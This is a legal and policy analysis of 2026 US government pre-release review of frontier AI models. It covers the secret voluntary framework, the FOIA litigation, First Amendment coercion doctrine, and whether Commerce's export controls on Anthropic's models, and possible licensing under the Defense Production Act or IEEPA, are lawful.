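The first test of whether review was voluntary came before the framework existed. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. On June 24 he spoke with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. By the next day, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison with the Anthropic model that had alarmed officials in April.

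On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. It had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was acting at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders.

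Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent names, the government gave feedback, and customers needed clearance before getting access.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk on its scale. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack by itself. OpenAI said such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and it gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. It therefore had some reason of its own to go slowly, though it had wanted a much wider launch.

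Testing continued for the next week and a half at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that the order does not mention. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later.

A White House official rejected that description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), adding that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official pointed to the order's disclaimer and said that all testing and meetings were voluntary. But OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Smillie's *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (2026). Altman said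 the company made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, but did not say what the changes were. He approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick."

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, although the order makes only the benchmark and the threshold secret. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration would not share material with everyone merely because it was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

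Officials presented the final version to invited companies the next day. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so participants have had to rely largely on memory, as Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported. People briefed on the meetings described the main terms to reporters for Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition.
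- It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

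The secrecy affects companies that are not told the details. Nolan (2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy and that critics feared Washington was quietly deciding who gets a head start. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody had said whether allies could qualify as trusted partners.

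### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). On September 1, it sued ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury in federal court in Washington and asked for a preliminary injunction. Writing for the group, Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the executive branch set up the process without any legal authority. The government can reply that an invitation needs no statute, so the missing authority matters only if the framework is more than an invitation.

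The first documents, totaling 132 pages, arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly everything was blacked out except the names of a few officials. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the program. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

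On October 30, ONCD wrote that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. It did supply an index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized:

| Record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity statute; privileged deliberations |
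| Draft of an executive order, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | Privileged deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which trusted partners had clearance | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 statute; confidential business information |

The claim of privileged deliberations looks weak for the framework itself, because that exemption protects discussion inside the government before a decision. The framework was final, and officials had already shown it to several companies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption does not cover the working law that an agency applies to the public. The national security claim is harder to overcome because judges rarely second-guess a decision to classify a document, but Protect Democracy can ask why an official in August spoke of the framework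 as unclassified. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims as of November 6.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. OpenAI (2026) described it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed and the first to reach its Critical level of cyber capability. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help.

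OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests after deciding the model might reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It gave the model first to a limited set of organizations, promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days, and kept the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. A more dangerous model than GPT-5.6 reached the public with less visible government involvement, which supports the White House's claim that companies make these decisions.

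The index of withheld records suggests the opposite. Officials were still sending labs the names of cleared partners on September 17, two weeks after Astra's debut and more than a month after the framework was complete. ONCD explained that the names came from confidential customer lists that labs had submitted. That matches Roytburg and Nolan's account of GPT-5.6 and suggests the June procedure became routine. The public part of the index does not identify the models or show what happened when officials did not clear a customer.

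### The argument that this is licensing

People with different politics have made this argument, including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration. Ball argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, according to Roytburg and Nolan. The argument can be split into five premises, and the administration or supporters of early access can dispute each one.

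1. Developers restrict new models when officials ask them to. OpenAI did so in June, although it had planned an open launch. The administration's answer is that a company is free to agree to a request. OpenAI also had security reasons to agree. A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders, and repairs take time. If banks, hospitals and utilities get it first, they can fix some of their systems before criminals have the same tool.

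2. Developers comply because they fear what officials could do if they refused. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the export controls on Anthropic an implicit threat to every future model. The administration can answer that OpenAI was already cooperating before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The Brennan Center also reported that Commerce apparently acted on a tip that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards, which is a security reason and not a penalty for skipping a review. Still, OpenAI had just watched the government force a rival's best models off the market, and a company can be intimidated by that whatever the reason for it.

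3. The government decides when the public gets a model. Lutnick wanted every relevant office to have approved GPT-5.6, and OpenAI waited for a green light. The White House denies that any permission existed. Supporters of early access would add that a developer racing its competitors is a poor judge of its own safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if users could easily defeat Fable's safeguards, the risk might justify intervention in any other technology. That is a good argument for outside testing, but it gives the administration no help in showing that the company remains free to ignore the result.

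4. The standards are secret and nobody can appeal. In June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. Since then the government has written a framework and gone through it with companies, so the complaint is less true of the large developers. Secrecy also has a security purpose, because a published threshold could show adversaries which capabilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score just below it. But this justifies hiding the tests. It does not explain why the public can't know who makes the decision or how a company can object to it.

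5. A system like this is licensing, whatever officials call it. The administration can reply that a license is a legal permission, and that releasing a product without a required one is an offense. No one commits an offense by releasing an AI model without review. This is correct as a matter of law, but critics are describing how the system works in practice, and there a developer's choice means little if it expects to lose its market for choosing wrongly.

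No developer is known to have released a covered model over the government's objections and suffered no harm, which would be the best evidence that the review is voluntary. The Brennan Center notes that a company could apparently go ahead if the 30 days ran out with a disagreement unresolved, but would have to expect a backlash. The GPT-5.6 episode fits the critics' description fairly well, because OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the restrictions but kept them until officials were satisfied. There is too little evidence on Astra to draw the same conclusion.

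Supporters of review also disagree about whether the government has too much power over it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, faulted Trump for not making the framework mandatory. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short to find the risks. Another gap is that the framework excludes open models, which are the hardest to control after release. A developer can monitor a closed model and cut off abusive users, but it cannot recall an open one. The framework makes sense mainly while closed models are well ahead of open ones.

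The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos, but its main fear is favoritism. Under secret rules, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. They could also delay one company's model while letting a competitor in which the President's family had invested release its own. Nobody has shown that either has happened, but the 28 withheld emails and letters would help rule it out.

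### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a private company, even forcefully, but the First Amendment forbids them to use threats to suppress speech that they could not lawfully ban.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and gave the lists to local police. One distributor stopped selling the listed books after officers came to ask what he had done about them. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, and the state argued that distributors could ignore its advice. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that people do not lightly disregard thinly veiled threats from officials.

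The Court applied this rule to pressure on a middleman in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the 2024 case about a New York regulator and the NRA's insurers. According to the NRA, the regulator, Maria Vullo, told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices were unanimous and used four questions as guides:

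- What were the official's words and tone?
- Did the official have regulatory authority over the company?
- Did the company perceive a threat?
- Did the official refer to adverse consequences?

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, shows how such a claim can fail. Two states and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and in many cases had begun doing so before officials contacted them, so the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to particular officials. They also could not show that it was likely to happen to them again.

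### What a developer would have to prove

If OpenAI had sued over the limits on GPT-5.6, the public evidence of a threat would have been mixed. Altman described the talks as collaborative, and nobody has reported that an official mentioned penalties. The two offices that made the request cannot ban a model themselves, but the Rhode Island commission also lacked the power to impose a ban. Lutnick can impose export controls. He had done so twelve days before he spoke with Altman, and he was asking about approval. A judge would probably want to see the private messages before deciding.

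Showing harm would be easier for OpenAI than it was for the *Murthy* plaintiffs, because officials made the request to OpenAI directly. But OpenAI would still have to prove that pressure caused the delay, and its own announcement would weaken that claim because it cited technical uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. OpenAI would have a stronger case against the narrower limits it had not expected, such as the approval of individual customers. Causation would be harder to prove for Astra, which OpenAI slowed after its own assessment.

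The developer would also need to convince the court that releasing a model is speech. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, the officials objected to ideas. Officials who want to delay a model because it can break into computers will answer that they are concerned with what it does. The developer's claim would be much stronger if officials had asked it to change the model's political answers before release.

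A developer could avoid the speech question by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act, arguing that agencies are running a licensing system that Congress never authorized. But the Act generally allows suits only over final agency action, which under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) means a completed decision with legal consequences. A request formally has no such consequences, but the D.C. Circuit has sometimes also considered how an agency acts in practice. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), it reviewed a guidance document because the agency treated it as binding. The outcome of such a case could therefore depend on the text of the framework, for instance on whether it tells officials how to respond when a developer releases a model without clearance.

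### Why developers have not sued

No developer is known to have sued over the framework or the request that preceded it. One reason is that a lawsuit would almost certainly have taken longer than the 13 days OpenAI waited for a broad release of GPT-5.6. Another is that a company that sues has to bring its next model to the same officials. Altman predicted in July that the next review would be "much smoother".

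Large developers may also like parts of the arrangement. OpenAI told officials that it wanted a repeatable process, and Just Security reported that the company planned to lobby for mandatory evaluations. A government review can make a company's safety claims more credible. Just Security argues that it can also protect leading firms from competition, since they help write the rules and choose the partners. That explanation is plausible but hard to test while the rules are secret.

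Even a developer that won might recover little money. After the Supreme Court ruled for the NRA, an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. An injunction against future pressure would be more useful, but the developer would need to show that officials were likely to threaten it again.

Customers and smaller labs have more reason to complain but a weaker case in court. A security firm that officials left off the list for GPT-5.6 could claim it lost two weeks of work to its competitors. Under *Murthy*, it would have to show that OpenAI would otherwise have given it access, and the evidence is probably in emails that ONCD refuses to release.

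## Whether giving access to a model is an export

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on export control law, which exists mainly to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from hostile countries. That law applies to Anthropic's ordinary customers only if using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. Commerce had held for years that using software this way does not count.

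### How export controls work

An export control requires a company to get a government license before it sends something abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department the power to require licenses for products with both civilian and military uses. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and Possible New Controls* (2018) describes the Act as the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations, the detailed rules that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers.

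The Bureau of Industry and Security has jurisdiction over far more items than it restricts. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover all items in the United States and all US-origin items abroad, with exceptions such as published information. A toaster in Ohio is covered, but its owner can ship it abroad without a license unless another rule requires one. Whether a license is required can depend on the item, the country, the recipient or the intended use.

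The dispute over Anthropic's models turns on a few defined terms:

- Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The blueprint of a jet engine is technology, but the engine is not.
- A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives either one in a spoken or written exchange, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*.
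- A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers foreign companies.
- A deemed export is a release to a foreign person inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled blueprint to a German colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to Germany.

BIS usually imposes a new license requirement by publishing a rule. It can also privately notify one company that it now needs a license, by sending an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before it published broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A letter is faster than a published proposal, which would give the buyer months to stock up.

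### The June 12 letter and its withdrawal

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and Lutnick's letter arrived three days later. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter restricted sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to foreign persons inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The restrictions had no end date. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) reprinted.

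Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what prompted the directive. The administration said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the finding was narrow and involved only things that other public models could also do.

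Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick lifted part of the requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

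On June 30, BIS withdrew the controls on both models after evaluating "the diversion risks now presented", according to a post by Lutnick quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that an item reaches someone other than its intended recipient. By then, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a letter described by DW. It had also promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. Commerce thus used export law to obtain commitments about a developer's safeguards and releases, without publicly deciding any license application.

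### The two provisions Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter, a section of the 2018 Act and a section of the regulations.

The Act, at 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), requires Commerce to control the export of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It expressly allows interim controls, such as "informing a person that a license is required". This is the strongest part of the government's case, because Congress expected that a new technology might become dangerous before BIS could write a rule, and a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software is a reasonable candidate for such a technology.

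However, § 4817 in the U.S. Code limits these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires a process involving several departments and public comment. The departments must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would actually limit its spread. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed this process and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"*, 2026).

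Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but don't have to approve an is-informed letter. He also denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

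Kessler's answer does not address the review that § 4817 requires. The members had asked how the government identified the models as an emerging technology, which comes before any license application. The section's words "including through interim controls" describe a way to control technology that the process has already identified. The government could argue that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for public comments, but that is a sensible reason for Congress to have written the section differently.

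15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) avoids this problem. BIS may apply it to any item within its jurisdiction, listed or not, if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Kessler's testimony is much more convincing here because the regulation has no identification process. Mayer Brown also thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities give the finding of risk a factual basis.

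Section 744.22 is a difficult basis for the restriction because Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Anthropic needed a license to let a nurse in Canada use Fable, for example, though she has no obvious connection to Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The government can reply that spies can hide their identities by opening accounts through companies in friendly countries. Semafor reported that officials were worried about the links to China of one Mythos partner, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Anthropic's inability to sort its users strengthens the government's argument, because a ban on Chinese users alone might have been easy to evade.

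It is harder to explain why the risk came only from Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. A developer that won't fix a weakness presents a greater risk of diversion than one that will, so the company's behavior could explain the difference if the official's account is right.

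Both provisions apply only to an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, so the government must show that one of these occurred, even if its fear of foreign spies is well founded. Whether it can show this depends on which part of Anthropic's business is at issue.

### Model weights

Anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and enough computing power can run a copy, so a developer that sends its weights to a laboratory abroad has handed over the product. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

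BIS has treated model weights as technology before. In January 2025, under the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some advanced models on its control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, but did not remove the entry for weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The lack of an enforced entry did not by itself invalidate Lutnick's letter, because § 744.22 also covers unlisted items.

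If Anthropic wanted to copy Fable's weights to a data center in Ireland, Commerce could very plausibly require a license. But the export regulations don't cover published technology and software, so Commerce could not require one from a developer that has published its weights for anyone to download, even though such models are the hardest to recall.

Customers never receive Fable's weights, which stay on the servers that run the model, so a license requirement for weights alone would not have affected their access.

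### The running service

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer abroad who sends Fable a question and gets an answer never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Under the regulations, an inspection is a release only if it reveals technology or source code, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

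For comparison, suppose a machine shop in Michigan owns an export-controlled milling machine. A customer in France emails a drawing, and the shop mails back a finished part. The shop has exported the part, and may need a license for it, but it has not exported the machine, which is still in Michigan.

BIS reasoned similarly about cloud software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. Their weight is somewhat limited, because the regulations warn companies not to treat an advisory opinion as a ruling on whether an item falls under BIS's jurisdiction. BIS may also change its position. But the letter appears to assume that the power already exists, which is a weak basis for abandoning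 a position BIS had held since 2009.

Commerce's best reply is that if access lets a rival reproduce a model's abilities, it makes little difference that the developer never transferred the weights. A rival could do this through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models.

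Harvard Law Review answers with the rule on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. BIS excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backward from it to source code. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. The analogy is limited because the exclusion covers only releases inside the United States, and a company that sends object code abroad is still exporting software. However, a user abroad does not receive Fable's object code.

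Distillation requires far more questions than an ordinary customer asks. The risk of it could justify limits on bulk use or on accounts linked to foreign laboratories, but it's a poor reason to stop a nurse in Canada from asking one question.

The regulations exempt published software, and Harvard Law Review suggests that a model available to so many people might qualify. Anthropic could use this as a defense, but claiming to have published the model would fit badly with its main and stronger argument, that customers never receive it.

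The government could also cite Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which already restrict some cloud services, as an example of controlling a service. Those sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers a wider range of dealings with foreigners than the export rules do. The Act also protects "informational materials" such as books and films from the President's controls. Harvard Law Review treats this protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. But Congress cross-referenced it in § 4817, one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, so a challenger could raise it against his order too.

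On balance, the claim that giving access to the service is an export is the weakest part of the government's theory, and it affected nearly everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as expanding export law to "the mere usage" of models.

### Individual answers

Rozenshtein argues that some of a model's outputs could themselves be technology. If a model gives a foreign user information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks, that information has gone to a foreign person in a written exchange. Showing that the developer exported the answer would then not require proving that access to the model is a release.

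This theory fits the regulations better than a ban on the service does, and it matches the government's fear about what the model might tell people. But it covers only some answers. If the nurse asks Fable to summarize a lease, she receives no technology in the legal sense. If she asks for facts found in any textbook, she receives published information, which BIS doesn't control.

Lutnick's order named the two models rather than a category of outputs, and it did not specify which controlled items the models would help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most potential access, which BIS has distinguished from release.

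To justify banning all access because some answers are dangerous, the government has to argue that Anthropic could not block those answers. Rozenshtein identifies this as the factual dispute between the two sides. If Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, every foreign account was a possible route to controlled information, and a temporary ban until Anthropic fixed the safeguards would be fairly reasonable. A total ban was disproportionate if the safeguards mostly worked. The public evidence does not settle this because Commerce has not published its assessment.

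Under this theory, an answer that contains controlled technology would be an export whether or not BIS had sent the developer a letter. All developers, including OpenAI, Google and companies that sell AI tools for finding software flaws, would therefore already have to screen their models' outputs for export violations. Mayer Brown warns that companies selling such tools could face the same treatment if BIS extends the letter's reasoning.

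### A developer's own foreign staff

Lutnick's order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the government has a good argument that giving some of them access is an export. A British researcher who works directly with Fable's weights in San Francisco, for example, has access to the model itself. According to the Harvard Law Review, this is probably a release of technology, which would make it a deemed export to Britain.

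Weights resemble object code in that a computer runs them and people can't read them. A lawyer for Anthropic could therefore argue that the exclusion for object code protects its staff too. BIS's earlier decision to list weights as technology weakens this argument. So does the fact that an employee who copies the weights has a working model and does not need to reverse engineer anything.

The case for calling access an export is much weaker when an employee only types questions into Fable, as a customer would. So a lawful order might cover the British researcher but not her colleague in sales, even though both are foreign.

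Section 744.22 is hard to apply even to the British researcher, because it concerns the intelligence services of listed countries and Britain is not listed. BIS would have to find a risk that the weights would pass through her to China or Russia. It could make that finding more easily about a particular person than about every foreign employee.

A strict order could also make the original problem worse. Rozenshtein warned that it might lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards. Over time, American developers would struggle to recruit foreign scientists if a letter could stop their work overnight. Lutnick removed the restriction on Anthropic's staff for Mythos on June 26 and for Fable on June 30.

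### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the letter, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give Commerce much of the power that Lutnick claimed. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to the exports, reexports and transfers that the 2018 Act covers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

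The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat who also supported the bill, said existing laws did not "explicitly cover" remote access. The House passed the bill on January 12 by 369 votes to 22, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It was still pending at the end of June.

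Opponents of the order argue that Congress would not need to grant Commerce a power it already had. The bill is useful evidence for this but not decisive, because only one chamber had passed it and legislators sometimes write a law to remove doubt. Amo's word "explicitly" leaves that possibility open. The debate was also mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centers, not about people using chatbots. But the three advisory opinions also support the opponents' argument, and together this evidence makes it unlikely that Congress gave Commerce this power in 2018 without anyone noticing.

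The bill's text covers any foreign person, although one supporter described it on the floor as aimed at users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. If it became law, a future Secretary could therefore repeat much of Lutnick's order without having to call a chatbot's answer a release. The Secretary would still need to show that the model is an item under BIS's jurisdiction and make a finding about the risk of its use.

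The policy argument for such a law is strong. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that a company that can't buy a technology "shouldn't be able to rent it either". A foreign intelligence service looking for flaws in American software can get most of what it needs from an account, without owning the weights. Two other members introduced a Cloud Security Act on the day of Lutnick's partial authorization. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious use of chips to Commerce, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Its sponsors also assumed that existing controls do not adequately address remote access.

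### After the withdrawal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a more cautious legal route when it wrote a public rule about cloud computing in November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a license to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data center that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Because the rule regulates the shipment of chips, which is an export in the ordinary sense, BIS did not have to treat renting out computing power as an export.

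BIS could also regulate models more openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it use a temporary category on its control list for items whose final classification is undecided. If BIS published an entry with technical thresholds, every developer would know which models worry the government. This would address the complaint about secrecy and unequal treatment, but not the objection that a customer who uses a model receives no export.

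No later is-informed letter about an AI model is publicly known, although BIS and the recipients normally keep such letters private. Kessler made clear in July that BIS could send more. S&P Global reported that when Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that bypass the process in Trump's June order, and that the industry now knows this. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence that the reviews are voluntary. A developer that skips a review risks having BIS restrict its model the same day, even if a court might later find that BIS had no power to do so.

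## Whether the government could require a license before release

The tools Kessler described apply only to exports, and Commerce has used them on a single AI developer. Under a licensing rule, every developer would need permission before releasing a new frontier model, even to Americans. Trump's June order disclaims any such requirement. A President can easily remove that disclaimer, but finding a legal basis for the license would be much harder.

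No federal statute mentions licenses for releasing AI models, so the government would have to base a license requirement on a law written for another purpose. Parts of President Joe Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 relied on two such laws, the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to help the military get what it needed from private industry. The act lets a President put defense orders ahead of other work, allocate scarce materials, subsidize production and collect information from companies.

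Biden used the power to collect information. Under the order, which he signed on October 30, 2023, a company that was training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model" had to tell the government about:

- its training plans, and how it protected the training from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

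Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had reached the higher figure at the time. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

Biden's executive order required developers to report red-teaming results to the government but did not require them to get approval before release. A developer could have released a model that performed very poorly in red-teaming, as long as it reported the results.

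Opponents still thought Biden had stretched the Act. Its purpose is to get things made for national defense, but he was using it to collect safety information about commercial products. His administration could point to section 705, which lets the President gather information about the country's industrial base, and which Commerce had long used to survey industries such as shipbuilding. That is a fairly good answer for a single survey, but Biden wanted ongoing reports, and in September 2024 Commerce proposed to collect them every quarter, which looks more like supervision. The 2024 Republican platform raised a political objection too, promising to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation.

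No court ruled on the reporting duty before Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told officials to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the goal of American dominance in AI. The Commerce Department never finished its rule requiring quarterly reports.

The Defense Production Act would be a weak basis for a license. Its power to collect information from companies doesn't let the government forbid what they are doing. The allocation power is more promising, because it lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. He could try to reserve advanced chips for developers that submit their models for review. But Congress barred him from using this power to control the general distribution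 of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military can't otherwise get enough of it without serious disruption. Chips might meet that test in a war, but a finished model probably wouldn't, because its developer can copy it at almost no cost.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a President who has declared a national emergency regulate or block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes entirely or substantially from abroad. Most US sanctions rest on this law. Biden used it in 2023 to propose requiring cloud companies to report foreigners who train large models on their computers.

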